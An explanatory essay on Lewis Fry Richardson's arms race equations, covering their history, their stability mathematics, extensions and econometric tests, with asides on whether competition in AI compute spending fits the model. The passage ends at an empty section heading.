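# Richardson's arms race equations and whether they describe AI rivalry

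## Where the equations came from and what they were meant to explain

The Richardson equations are a mathematical model of an arms race between two rivals. Each side has an equation for how fast its arms grow or shrink. This rate rises with the rival's arms and falls with the burden of the side's own arms. A standing grievance against the rival adds a constant amount to the rate, while goodwill subtracts one. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, first worked out the idea during the First World War. Smith (2020) observes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that the equations have given most people who have studied arms races since then a basic structure for the subject, as supply and demand curves do for economists.

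Government officials and technology executives now also speak of a race in artificial intelligence (AI). Although Richardson built his model for battleships and army budgets, it offers a way to work out what calling AI rivalry a race implies.

### Richardson and his work on war

Richardson (1881–1953) grew up in Newcastle upon Tyne in a family of Quakers, a Christian movement with a long pacifist tradition. He studied at Cambridge and then held several short-lived jobs. In one of them, a peat company asked him how best to drain a bog (Ashford 2004, *Richardson, Lewis Fry*). The equations for the flow of water had no exact solution, so he developed methods for solving them approximately, and later saw that the same methods might forecast the weather. In 1913 he took charge of a Meteorological Office observatory in Scotland.

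The war made that post uncomfortable. When Richardson's superiors wanted him to work out how ground tremors could reveal the position of guns, he found ways to avoid the task, according to Watson (2026) in *Lewis Fry Richardson*. In 1916 he resigned and went to France as a driver for the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker volunteer service, taking the draft of his weather book with him. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, repeats the account in the weather book's preface that the draft was lost during a battle in 1917 and found months later under a heap of coal.

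Richardson also wrote an essay, *Mathematical Psychology of War*, between ambulance duties. He paid for the printing himself in 1919 and dedicated the essay to his convoy. Google Arts & Culture puts the edition at only 300 copies. The essay chiefly proposed that the rate at which one nation's warlike activity increases depends on the opposing nation's current activity. "Warlike activity" was a loose notion. *Cloudy With a Chance of War*, in Nautilus, reports that one comrade remembered him explaining, "let x be the will to hate".

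He then left the subject for some fifteen years, mostly to work on psychology. The failure of the Geneva disarmament conference brought him back to it in 1935. This time he used arms spending as his measure of warlike activity, and Ashford reports that he found a rough match with the years before both world wars. He published his equations in the journal *Nature* in the same week that Japan was threatening China and Italy was mobilising against Abyssinia, and Time magazine printed them a week later. Richardson's 91-page monograph, *Generalized foreign politics* (1939), presented the full theory shortly before the Second World War.

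Richardson retired early, in 1940, to study war full time. No publisher would take the resulting books, so he issued them himself on microfilm. *Arms and Insecurity*, which contains the fullest version of the arms race model, appeared in print only in 1960, seven years after his death. Most later work on the equations starts from that book.

### Arming without wanting war

Richardson's equations describe two countries that distrust each other. Each feels less safe because of the other's weapons and adds to its own, which alarms the other into adding more. Both arsenals can grow without either government wanting war, or even superiority.

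Richardson's personal opinion was that much of what people condemn as aggressive intention is only defensiveness. He wrote this in a passage of *Arms and Insecurity* that appears in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, lecture notes from Florida State University. His equations represent defensiveness as the strength of a country's response to its rival's arms, and include aggressive intent among the grievances, which operate whatever the rival does. If the responses are strong enough, two countries with no grievances can still arm against each other faster and faster. An outsider who sees only the growing arsenals cannot tell whether defensiveness or aggressive intent is driving the growth.

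This was an unusual way to write about war. Diplomatic historians explained wars by ultimatums, alliances and territorial claims, and strategists treated war as an instrument that governments use for a purpose. Richardson left all of that out. The psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport, in his encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, compares the result to Tolstoy's view of history, in which great events sweep individuals along much as natural forces would. He also connects it with Richardson's work as a meteorologist, since meteorologists get used to the idea that what looks like chance turns out to follow laws if one can gather and process enough information.

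Still, Richardson claimed less than this may suggest. He wrote that the equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Rapoport takes him to have meant that prudence and strategy do matter, but that he set them aside to get a crude model he could solve and others might build on. The model is therefore conditional, and a government that does stop to think may behave differently without showing that Richardson reasoned badly.

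The arms equations also differed from Richardson's work on the atmosphere in that x could stand for a budget, a number of warships or a degree of hatred. In physics, as Smith points out, Richardson knew exactly what each symbol stood for and how to measure it. Because x has no fixed meaning, people have been able to apply the model to almost any rivalry, but they have to decide what x is before they can test it.

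### Lord Grey and the lesson of 1914

Richardson's equations expressed something close to what many people after 1918 already believed about how the war had come about. The best-known statement of this view came from Lord Grey, who as Foreign Secretary had taken Britain into the war. In his 1925 memoirs, he described the enormous growth of armaments in Europe and the insecurity and fear that came with it, and concluded that "it was these that made war inevitable" (quoted in The Concord Review's *World War One*, 2024). Smith cites another of Grey's statements, that armaments on one side mean there must be armaments on the others, and notes that Richardson himself cited Grey. The memoirs could not have influenced Richardson's original essay, however, because it is six years older.

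The view was attractive because it explained how a catastrophe could follow from decisions that each government could defend as a precaution, without putting the whole blame on one country. It also suggested a remedy. In extracts that a New Zealand newspaper, the *Thames Star*, printed as *War Is Disaster* (1925), Grey wrote that the public was coming to understand that competition in armaments does not bring security. He wrote that it had yet to grasp that only a sense of security will stop armaments from growing.

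Grey was defending his own record, and the claim that armaments made the war inevitable suited a minister who had failed to prevent it. The historian writing in The Concord Review remarks that he was always fond of accounts that played down human agency. But the worry predated the war and was not only British. Early in 1914 Kurt Riezler, secretary to the German chancellor, published a pseudonymous book in which he called the unprecedented level of armament perhaps the most urgent and difficult problem of the time.

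Grey conflated the claim that arms on one side produce arms on the other with the claim that arms produce war. Only the first claim is in Richardson's equations. Richardson suggested that runaway growth in arms could end in war, but as Smith notes, it could in principle end in bankruptcy instead, and Richardson himself recorded that some wars had no arms race before them. A person can therefore accept the equations as an account of how rivals arm and reject Grey's account of 1914, or the other way round.

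### McNamara's speech of 1967

The first of Grey's claims reappeared at the centre of American nuclear policy half a century after the war. On 18 September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told a meeting of newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco that the United States and the Soviet Union influence one another's strategic plans whatever either of them intends, and that a buildup of nuclear forces on either side will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He said that "it is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race". Michael Krepon quotes these lines in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) and considers them the best definition of the idea that anyone has provided.

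McNamara was thinking of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles and which the Soviet Union had begun to deploy. According to the summary of his speech in Canada Declassified's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, he argued that if the United States responded with a heavy defence of the whole country, Soviet planners would have a strong motive to build enough extra offensive missiles to cancel it out. Both sides would then have spent a great deal without becoming safer. He had made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, three months earlier at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

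Part of the mechanism lay in how military planners work. McNamara said in the same speech (*"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, 1967) that a country's safety depends on assuming the worst plausible case about an opponent's capabilities and intentions and being able to cope with it. If both sides follow that rule, each prepares for more than the other is likely to have, and those preparations then raise the other's next worst-case estimate. McNamara had once been comfortable with this. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to work out what any reasonable person would say the country needed in strategic forces, and then to buy twice as much.

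In Richardson's basic equations, each side responds to the arms the other has at that moment. McNamara spoke of reactions to "realistically potential actions" as well as to actual ones, so a country might respond to a weapon its rival had not yet built.

McNamara also used the speech to announce that the United States would build a limited missile defence directed at China, which was at odds with his own argument. The idea that arming provokes arming had practical appeal because it seemed to imply that restraint would invite restraint, but it met determined opponents. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense who supported arms control, said that in his experience the Soviets built up both when the Americans built up and when they slowed down. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study for an American defence think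 tank, accept that the two countries took account of each other's forces but report no evidence that American restraint ever brought restraint in return. Brown's remark is an aphorism and the study argues a policy case, so neither settles the matter. Whether one side can slow a race by holding back depends on whether the other side is reacting to it.

### Rates of change, stocks and flows

To follow the argument beyond this point a reader needs a few concepts, none of them difficult.

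A rate of change is how fast a quantity is rising or falling at a given moment. If a country has 500 missiles and is adding 20 a year, the level is 500 and the rate of change is 20 a year. Mathematicians write the rate of change of x over time as dx/dt.

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, based on the present state of things. To find future levels, one starts from today's levels, calculates the change over a short interval, adds it on, and repeats from the new levels. Richardson used this method in his trial weather forecast.

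Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each and react only to each other's arsenals. Every year, each adds a tenth of the number the other had at the start of that year. Both have 110 missiles after one year, 121 after two, and about 214 after eight. The arsenals double under this rule without either country deciding to double them, and the additions get larger every year because the arsenal each side is reacting to keeps growing.

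A stock is the amount that exists at a moment, such as the warheads in a country's arsenal, while a flow is the amount added or spent over a period, such as the warheads built in a year or the annual defence budget. The two can change differently. If a navy buys five ships a year and scraps two, its purchases stay constant while its fleet grows by three ships a year.

When Richardson turned to data, he used defence budgets for x and y, the levels of arms, even though a budget is a flow, the amount spent in a year. The rate of change then becomes the increase in the budget from one year to the next. A country that spends the same sum every year therefore shows no change, even if its arsenal keeps growing.

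The same choice comes up with AI. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the capacity installed on a given day is a stock. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as those chips and data centres, and it is a flow. If a firm's capex stays at $50 billion a year for three years, its compute will keep rising as long as it installs more capacity than it retires. An analyst who treats capex as the firm's "arms" will conclude that it has stopped arming, while one who uses compute will conclude that it is still arming.

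Calling AI a race does not explain why anyone in it is spending. A company may order chips because a competitor has, because its customers want more than it can supply, or because chips have become cheaper. A government may fund data centres for reasons that have little to do with any other government. Spending would rise on both sides in all of these cases, but Richardson's equations describe only one particular kind of race. For AI to be that kind, both rivals must have some measurable quantity that serves as armament. How fast each side adds to it must depend on how much the other side has. The cost of what a side already has must hold back its further growth, and both sides must adjust smoothly, without long delays or sudden jumps. Officials and firms call AI a race, but do these conditions hold for the states and companies running it?

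## How the two equations work

Let x be the arms of one country and y the arms of its rival. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first equation describes the first country and the second describes its rival. Only x and y change over time. The other six letters are constants, and their values determine what the model predicts.

### The terms and their units

The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival. The reaction coefficient, k, is how much the first country adds in a year for each unit of arms the rival has. If k is 0.3 and the rival has 100 missiles, the reaction adds 30 missiles a year. Richardson called k and l "defence coefficients" and took both to be positive.

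The term −ax represents how a country's own arms slow its buildup, which Richardson attributed to the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences. If the fatigue coefficient a is 0.5 and the country has 40 missiles, this term reduces its growth by 20 missiles a year.

The remaining term, g, is the constant grievance. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) describes g and h as feelings about the treaty situation rather than about arms. They are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one.

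When x and y count the same thing, all four coefficients k, l, a and b are rates per year. The grievance terms are measured in arms per year. If x is a number of missiles, g is measured in missiles per year. If x is an annual budget in pounds, g is the number of pounds that grievance adds to the budget each year.

The rivals need not hold the same kind of arms. Smith mentions the old contest between castle design and siege trains, where k would have to convert one into the other. Changing the units of y changes k and l in opposite directions, so their product kl stays the same. The stability of the race depends on that product.

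The two countries in the earlier example, which each added a tenth of the other's arsenal every year, had reaction coefficients of 0.1 and no fatigue or grievance. If two countries have no arms and no grievances, they stay disarmed. Richardson called this "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction". Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, suggest Canada and the United States as an example. But if two countries scrap all their weapons while their grievances, g and h, are still positive, dx/dt equals g and dy/dt equals h, so both begin to rearm at once. A country that disarms alone also rearms, because its rival still has weapons.

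### Equilibrium and stability

An equilibrium is a pair of levels at which neither side's arms are changing. Setting dx/dt to zero and rearranging gives the level at which the first country would stop, for any given level of its rival:

x = (ky + g)/a

The same step for the rival gives:

y = (lx + h)/b

On a graph with x along one axis and y along the other, these are two straight lines that slope upwards. The equilibrium is the point where they cross. Substituting one line into the other gives its position:

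x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

If ab equals kl, the lines are parallel and normally never meet. Otherwise they cross exactly once, though possibly at negative values.

Whether the two countries return to that point after a disturbance depends on how strongly an increase on one side comes back to it through the other. Suppose the first country raises its arms by one unit and keeps them there. Its rival's stopping level goes up by l/b. That in turn raises the first country's own stopping level by k/a times l/b. If this product is less than one, each round of reaction is smaller than the one before, and the increases die away. If it is more than one, each round is larger. The equilibrium is therefore stable when kl/ab is less than one, which is the same as

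ab > kl

For the pair of countries to be stable, the product of their fatigue coefficients must exceed the product of their reaction coefficients. The pair can therefore be stable even when one country reacts strongly (k is large), as long as the other reacts weakly enough (l is small).

The formal derivation, which Florida State University's lecture notes set out, starts by measuring both sides' arms from the equilibrium point, which removes g and h from the equations. It then looks for solutions that grow or shrink at a constant proportional rate λ. Such a rate has to satisfy:

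λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

The two solutions are:

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

A disturbance decays if λ is negative and grows if it is positive. Both values of λ are negative exactly when ab is greater than kl. When k and l are positive, the quantity under the square root is never negative, so λ has no imaginary part, which repeating cycles would require. Two rivals that obey these equations can approach a balance or move ever further from it, but their arms cannot rise and fall indefinitely unless the equations include delays.

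### A race that settles and a race that does not

Suppose two identical countries have fatigue coefficients of 0.5, reaction coefficients of 0.3 and grievance terms of 10. Then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09. Since ab is larger than kl, the equilibrium is stable, at (5 + 3)/0.16, or 50 units for each country.

If both sides start with no arms, only the grievance terms contribute at first, and each side adds 10 units a year. When each has 10 units, reaction adds 3 a year and fatigue subtracts 5, so growth slows to 8. At 50 units each, reaction adds 15, grievance adds 10 and fatigue subtracts 25, so growth stops.

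Suppose both reaction coefficients rise to 0.6 and everything else stays the same. When each country has 10 units, its arms grow by 6 − 5 + 10, or 11 units a year, which is faster than at the start. When each has 50 units, growth is 15 a year. The equilibrium is now unstable because kl, at 0.36, is larger than ab. It is also at minus 100 units each, so two countries with positive arms move away from it from the beginning.

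| Years after starting from zero | Arms of each side, reaction coefficients 0.3 | Arms of each side, reaction coefficients 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 5 | 32 | 65 |
| 10 | 43 | 172 |
| 20 | 49 | 639 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,909 |

For the first year or two, the columns are so close that an observer with imperfect figures might not tell them apart. But the yearly additions shrink in one column and grow in the other. Richardson therefore distinguished the velocity of an arms race from its acceleration, and treated acceleration as the sign of danger.

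In the unstable case, the percentage growth rate falls from about 25% a year after five years to about 12% after twenty, because the constant grievance of 10 shrinks relative to the growing arsenal. The rate approaches 10% a year, the value of the positive λ, at which arms double about every seven years.

With the lower reaction coefficients, the two values of λ are −0.2 and −0.8. If the two countries are identical, any excess in their combined arms over the equilibrium level decays at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it halves in about three and a half years. Any gap between them decays at a rate of 0.8 a year and halves in less than a year.

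Suppose one country's level suddenly jumps from 50 to 70 while the other's is still at 50. The second country climbs for a little over two years, to nearly 55, before both drift back down. The two become nearly equal long before they return to their old level. An observer who saw only those two years might mistake the second country's buildup in response to the first for the start of a runaway race, though the equations are stable.

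### Grievances and what a country reacts to

The grievance terms, g and h, do not appear in the condition ab > kl, so they move the equilibrium but do not affect whether it is stable. In the stable example, doubling both terms to 20 moves the equilibrium from 50 units each to 100. If only the first country's term doubles, the equilibrium moves to about 81 units for that country and 69 for its rival, so one country's grievance also raises its rival's arms, even when the rival's own grievance has not changed.

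In an unstable race, grievances do affect the direction. If two contented countries have reaction coefficients of 0.6 and grievance terms of minus 10, the equilibrium is at plus 100. If both start at 101, they race upwards, and if both start at 99, they disarm, slowly at first and then faster. Contented countries with strong reactions therefore race only if they start with large enough arsenals.

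When two countries disarm, the equations allow their arms levels to fall below zero. To make sense of negative arms, Richardson redefined x as one country's defence budget minus its exports to the other, using trade as a measure of cooperation. A negative x then means that the country cooperates more than it threatens.

The claim that grievances do not affect stability seems odd, since one would expect bitter enemies to be more prone to a runaway race than mildly suspicious neighbours. It depends partly on the assumption that each country reacts to the absolute size of its rival's arsenal. Richardson also tried a version in which a country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals, y − x, which he associated with rivalry rather than fear. This adds the reaction coefficient to the fatigue coefficient, so the equilibrium is always stable. He considered this version inadequate because arms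 races do occur, although he had "no doubt" that rivalry has some effect.

In 1967, William Caspary raised the related objection that countries respond to relative rather than absolute levels of arms. *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) builds this idea into a more general model, in which multiplying every country's arms by the same number leaves their reactions unchanged. A country with 100 missiles facing a rival with 100 would then react the same way as one with 1,000 facing a rival with 1,000.

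On that assumption, grievances can determine whether a race continues. In an invented example, each country's yearly addition is ten times the ratio of its rival's arms to its own, minus a fixed drag of 12, plus its grievance. For two equal countries the ratio is one, so the addition is the grievance minus 2. With a grievance of 1, both cut one unit a year. With a grievance of 3, both add a steady one unit a year for as long as the rule holds, however large their arsenals become. Richardson's result that grievances have no bearing on whether a race runs away therefore depends on his particular equations and is not a general finding about arms races.

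Countries may also react to the arms a rival is adding rather than to those it already has. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) examines a version in which each side drifts back towards a normal level of arms but matches a fraction of any increase by the other. If each side answers ten new units with fewer than ten of its own, both return to their normal levels. The fatigue coefficients affect only how quickly this happens. Beckmann and colleagues find this version more plausible than the original, in which a large but unchanging arsenal provokes a neighbour year after year.

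### More than two rivals

Richardson extended the equations to any number of countries by giving each one a separate reaction coefficient for every other. If all n countries are identical, each has n − 1 rivals, and adding the equations together gives a simple condition for stability:

(n − 1)k < a

With a reaction coefficient of 0.3 and a fatigue coefficient of 0.5, two countries settle, as before. Three countries with exactly the same coefficients do not, because each now reacts to two rivals and 2 × 0.3 is more than 0.5. Their arms end up growing at close to 10% a year, just as they did for two countries with reaction coefficients of 0.6. Any two of the three would be stable if the third did not exist. (Beckmann and colleagues give k < a as the condition for three identical parties, but that is the condition for two.)

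MacKay's *When Lanchester met Richardson* (2018) quotes Richardson as saying that three parties are always unstable together if every pair of them is unstable, and can be unstable even if every pair is stable. The stability condition becomes harder to meet with each new entrant. Five identical firms or governments would be stable only if their fatigue coefficient were more than four times as large as their reaction coefficient.

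This result assumes that each country responds to the total arms of all the others. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, suggests that countries might do this when all three are opposed, because each fears that the other two will combine against it. His model also predicts explosive growth in that case. But if each country reacted only to the average of its rivals' arms, the condition for stability would be k < a for any number of countries, so adding more would not make the race less stable.

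Alliances also affect stability. Richardson assumed that allies stop reacting to each other's arms, so the reaction coefficients between them fall to zero. If two of the three countries in the example become allies, the system becomes stable, and arms settle at about 114 units for each ally and 157 for the outsider. It is only just stable, though, so a disturbance takes about nine years to halve.

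Šiljak proves that, in general, if allies stop reacting to each other, a stable arms race stays stable and is likely to settle at a lower level. He admits that the proof does not cover an outsider who is alarmed by the new alliance and reacts more strongly to its members. This is a large exception, because alliances often alarm a common enemy.

A third party can also dampen a conflict. Beckmann and colleagues model a peacekeeping force that grows as two enemies arm and makes both cut back. In one of their numerical examples, the arms of all three rise and fall in endless cycles, which the ordinary equations for two rivals cannot produce.

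### What the fatigue coefficient measures

Richardson thought of the fatigue coefficient as a burden. Smith points out that it could just as well represent how fast a country moves towards its chosen level of arms, or the inertia of its bureaucracy. The equation is the same in each case, so it is impossible to tell from the equation alone which interpretation is correct.

To see how a burden can turn into a speed, rewrite the first equation as

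dx/dt = a(x* − x), where x* = (ky + g)/a

Here x* is the country's target. In the stable example it equals 0.6y + 20, so the country wants 20 units plus six-tenths of what its rival has. Each year it closes the gap at a rate set by a. Smith's historical example is Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

The model's predictions depend on which reading is used. Suppose the fatigue coefficient doubles from 0.5 to 1 in both countries. If it measures a burden, arms have become harder to sustain while reactions and grievances are unchanged, and the equilibrium falls from 50 units each to about 14. If it measures speed of adjustment, both countries have the same targets as before but move towards them faster. Keeping the targets fixed means that k and g double too, so the equilibrium stays at 50 and the two countries reach it in half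 the time.

Bureaucratic inertia is easiest to see when the model moves in yearly steps. A country's arms next year then equal (1 − a) times its arms this year, plus its reaction and its grievance. If a is 0.1, nine-tenths of this year's level carries over automatically, as one might expect if a ministry mostly renews what it already has. Richardson would read a low value of a as a sign that the country finds arms easy to bear, but it could also mean that the country is slow to change its plans.

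An analyst who estimates a from budgets and gets 0.1 has to decide which of these it is before judging whether the number is sensible. Raine and colleagues suggest that the restraint from cost works over about the lifetime of a national parliament. If that is five years, a is about 0.2. Two countries with this value of a and the reaction coefficients of 0.3 from the stable example would be in a runaway race.

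All of these readings treat *a* as a fixed positive number, which leaves out hard budget limits and any case in which spending pays for itself.

### Governments that stop to think

Richardson's remark about people who do not stop to think fits his equations because their coefficients are fixed. In the unstable example, a country reacts to its rival in the twentieth year exactly as it did in the first, even though experience has shown that every increase it makes brings a larger one in return. It does not consider where the race is heading or whether another response would leave it better off.

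Richardson left this out because, as he argues in his 1951 article, large groups behave more regularly than individuals. He thought it instructive to treat groups as if their behaviour were fully determined, as long as one remembers that this is "a caricature". He also left the names of the countries out of the equations because he supposed that all people share the same motives, so only the values of the constants would differ between nations.

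Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that states in Richardson's models make no decisions about building or using weapons. In the simplest version of his own model, two equal states choose in each period whether to build another unit of arms and whether to attack. If they are patient enough and care enough about conquest, both build until neither could win a war by adding one more unit while the other added none, and then they stop.

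The two states stop at two units of arms each if an attacker needs twice the defender's arms to win, and at eleven each if it needs only 1.1 times as many. A race between thoughtful governments can therefore also stop, but it does so because a small lead has become useless, whereas Richardson's race stops because of the burden of the arms the states already hold.

The economist Michael Intriligator kept the form of Richardson's equations but dropped the assumption that people act without thinking. *Some simple models of arms races* (Intriligator, 1964) restated the model in terms of reaction curves, which show the best stock of weapons for a country to hold given its opponent's stock. Smith reports that in 1975 Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the optimal strategies of two sides in a nuclear war.

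In a simplified version of such a derivation, a government wants to deter a nuclear attack, and its planners decide that 20 of its missiles must survive a first strike. If each enemy missile destroys 0.6 of a missile on average, the country needs 0.6y + 20 missiles, where y is the number the enemy has. This is the same target as in the stable example, but it comes from calculation, without fear or resentment. When both sides have 50 missiles, an all-out attack by either would destroy 30 and leave 20. The grievance term, 20, is now the size of the retaliatory force, and the reaction coefficient, 0.6, depends on how accurate the enemy's missiles are.

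In military terms, the stability condition limits how many enemy missiles each missile can destroy. If each can destroy 1.2 others, perhaps because it carries several warheads, the target becomes 1.2y + 20. No level of arms lets both countries meet this target, and their attempts to do so produce the runaway race in the right-hand column of the table.

Intriligator's answer weakens the objection that the equations apply only to people who do not think. It also makes the equations harder to interpret, because a good fit to the data would not show whether governments were reacting by reflex or by calculation. The difference matters for policy because a government that has calculated its reaction coefficient from the accuracy of enemy missiles will change it when that accuracy changes, while one that reacts by reflex might respond to reassurance.

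Deliberate strategy can also reverse the lesson that Lord Grey drew from 1914. In the missile example, suppose both sides agree to cut their arsenals from 50 to 25. A first strike would then destroy 15 and leave 10, too few to deter by the planners' own standard. Intriligator and his co-author Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarming races to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a 1986 article, replies that their results rest on questionable assumptions about when a nuclear attack would happen or be deterred and what a nuclear war would be like. The missile example has the same weakness, because it assumes that deterrence fails abruptly somewhere between 20 surviving missiles and 10.

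### Bankruptcy or war?

Under the equations, both sides' arms grow without limit in an unstable race. Richardson interpreted this as war. A critic, Professor Piaggio, remarked that "it might have seemed more natural to have taken it as bankruptcy". Richardson addressed the point in a passage of *Arms and Insecurity* headed "Bankruptcy or War?".

He answered that no state was known to have gone bankrupt through an arms race. He also thought that the tacit threats of a race strained diplomatic relations so much that people feel relief when war breaks out. Finally, he said that x stood for threats minus cooperation, not simply for a cost, and that military spending measured the threats only imperfectly.

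The historical reply is reasonable but incomplete, because states might avoid bankruptcy by arming more slowly as costs rise, in which case the race would never have grown without limit. The remark about relief is psychologically plausible, and it implies that war comes at some finite level of tension, but the equations contain no such level. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding a threshold beyond which the conflict changes in nature and open hostilities begin. The threshold's value would have to come from outside the model, and without it nobody can use the equations to predict whether or when war will begin.

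Richardson's most useful answer is to redefine x as threats minus cooperation, since trade or diplomacy could then offset a growing arsenal. But this makes the model less precise, because a threat has no natural unit and Piaggio's question was about money.

A country's arms spending cannot outgrow its economy indefinitely. Suppose a country spends 5% of its national income on arms, its arms spending grows at 10% a year and its economy grows at 3%. The share would reach 10% after about ten years, 40% after about thirty and 100% after about 43. Long before then, the country would have to slow down, find new resources, reach an agreement or fight, and the constants in Richardson's equations would change.

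## How the equations are tested, and results outside the Cold War

Researchers estimate the coefficients for real rivals from records of what each side spent or built. They then test whether the reaction coefficient differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it does not, both sides may still be arming, but the records provide no evidence that either is doing so because of the other.

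### From equation to regression

Regression is a statistical method for finding the coefficients that make a set of explanatory variables best fit a series of observed figures. Richardson's equations need several changes before anyone can use regression to fit them to budget data.

Most governments set budgets once a year, so researchers replace the continuous rate dx/dt with the change from one year to the next. A common version is:

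xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = kyₜ₋₁ − axₜ₋₁ + g + eₜ

Here t is the year, and eₜ is an error term for everything the equation leaves out, such as an election or a bad harvest. Richardson's own equations have no such term. Researchers usually assume that the errors average zero and that one year's error is unrelated to the next year's.

Some studies use the rival's current arms, yₜ, which is closer to Richardson's original. Nikolaidou (1999), in *Defence Spending and Economic Growth*, objects that a government cannot know what its rival is spending this year when it sets its own budget. Using yₜ also biases the regression if each budget depends on the other in the same year. A chance event that raises x then also raises y, so the estimated effect of y on x wrongly includes part of the rise in x.

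Researchers must then choose how to measure arms. Smith names the logarithm of military spending and its share of national income as popular choices, with counts of warheads as an alternative. The choice can determine whether a country appears to be arming or disarming. If its economy grows by 6% and its military budget by 4%, its spending rises but its share of national income falls. Comparing two countries' spending also requires an exchange rate, and Smith warns that estimates can be quite sensitive to the rate chosen.

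Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, argues that a rival's buildup usually sets off programmes that last several years, so this year's arms depend on the rival's levels over many past years. A standard simplification gives each earlier year a fixed fraction of the weight of the year after it. Rattinger shows that this pattern can arise in two ways. A government may revise its estimate of the rival only gradually, or it may move only part of the way each year towards the arms it wants. When he combines the two, swapping their speeds leaves the coefficients unchanged, so the coefficients cannot be used to tell whether a government learns quickly and buys slowly or learns slowly and buys quickly.

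Researchers also add control variables. The usual one is national income, because Richardson's equations contain no budget limit and richer countries can afford more arms. The equation already includes last year's budget, which typically predicts this year's so well that adding the rival's arms improves the prediction only slightly.

### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test that arms race researchers have used heavily. The researcher first forecasts one country's spending from its own past spending, then adds the rival's past spending and forecasts again. If the second set of forecasts is better by more than chance would explain, the rival's spending "Granger-causes" the first country's. In the yearly equation above, this tests whether k differs from zero. The researcher then repeats the test with the two countries swapped.

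This test checks for prediction, which can mislead about causes. If one country learns that its neighbour will buy bombers in two years and raises its own budget at once, its spending moves first. The test may then show that this spending Granger-causes the neighbour's, although the planned bombers caused both increases. A reaction that takes less than a year is also a problem, because it looks simultaneous in yearly figures.

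Trends can also mislead, because two series that both drift upwards can fit each other closely even when nothing connects them. Researchers therefore check whether the series are cointegrated, which means that some fixed combination of them, such as one budget minus twice the other, keeps returning to the same level or trend. Nikolaidou cautions that these checks often miss the pattern they are meant to detect, and that their results depend on the years covered. For example, the share of national income that Britain spends on its military returns to a stable level over centuries of data, but appears to drift without limit over shorter periods.

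### Richardson's test on the years before 1914

Richardson's own test was much simpler. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and used their defence budgets for 1909 to 1913. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from the country budgets in Florida State University's lecture notes.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Increase in total |
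|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

Because the alliances were similar in size, Richardson assumed that they had the same reaction coefficient and the same fatigue coefficient. Adding his two equations together then gives:

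d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

If this is right, a graph of the yearly increase in the total against the total should be a straight line with slope k − a. Five budgets give four increases, and Richardson plotted each one against the average total for the two years it spans. The first point is an increase of 5.6 at an average total of 202.

The four points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73 per year. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), Richardson wrote that he had been "incredulous about the marvelously good fit". He concluded that foreign politics before the war had a machine-like quality, somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

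Since the slope is positive, k is larger than a, and by Richardson's condition the race was unstable. The line meets the horizontal axis at about £194 million, where the total would have stopped growing. Richardson interpreted that sum as the spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. The actual total in 1909 was £199 million, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I". On this account, a cut of less than 3% in the four countries' combined military budgets would have sent Europe towards disarmament.

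In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) used x in its later sense of threats minus cooperation. The £194 million therefore combines exports between the alliances with their grievances, and the graph doesn't show how much each contributes.

The graph also doesn't give k or a individually. A reaction coefficient (k) of 0.83 with a fatigue coefficient (a) of 0.1 gives the observed slope, and so does 1.73 with 1. More seriously, a reaction coefficient of zero would fit as well, if each alliance's arms grew in proportion to their own level at a rate of 0.73 a year. Richardson ruled this out by assuming that fatigue is positive, so his graph shows runaway growth but not that reaction caused it.

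Adding the two sides together also hides how each behaved separately. Richardson defended the practice by arguing that grouping nations smooths the statistics. Rattinger says he proved in a 1975 book that the pre-war figures disconfirm the two-nation model.

The equations closely fit the two alliances' total spending, but not the gap between them. Subtracting the equations instead of adding them, with the same simplifying assumptions, shows that the gap should approach a fixed level at a rate of k + a, which must be more than 0.73 a year. Its yearly changes should therefore shrink. Instead, the gap widened by £2.6 million, £6.7 million and £10.6 million in successive years, then narrowed by £6.9 million in 1913, when Germany raised its budget by two-fifths.

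### The same growth without a rival

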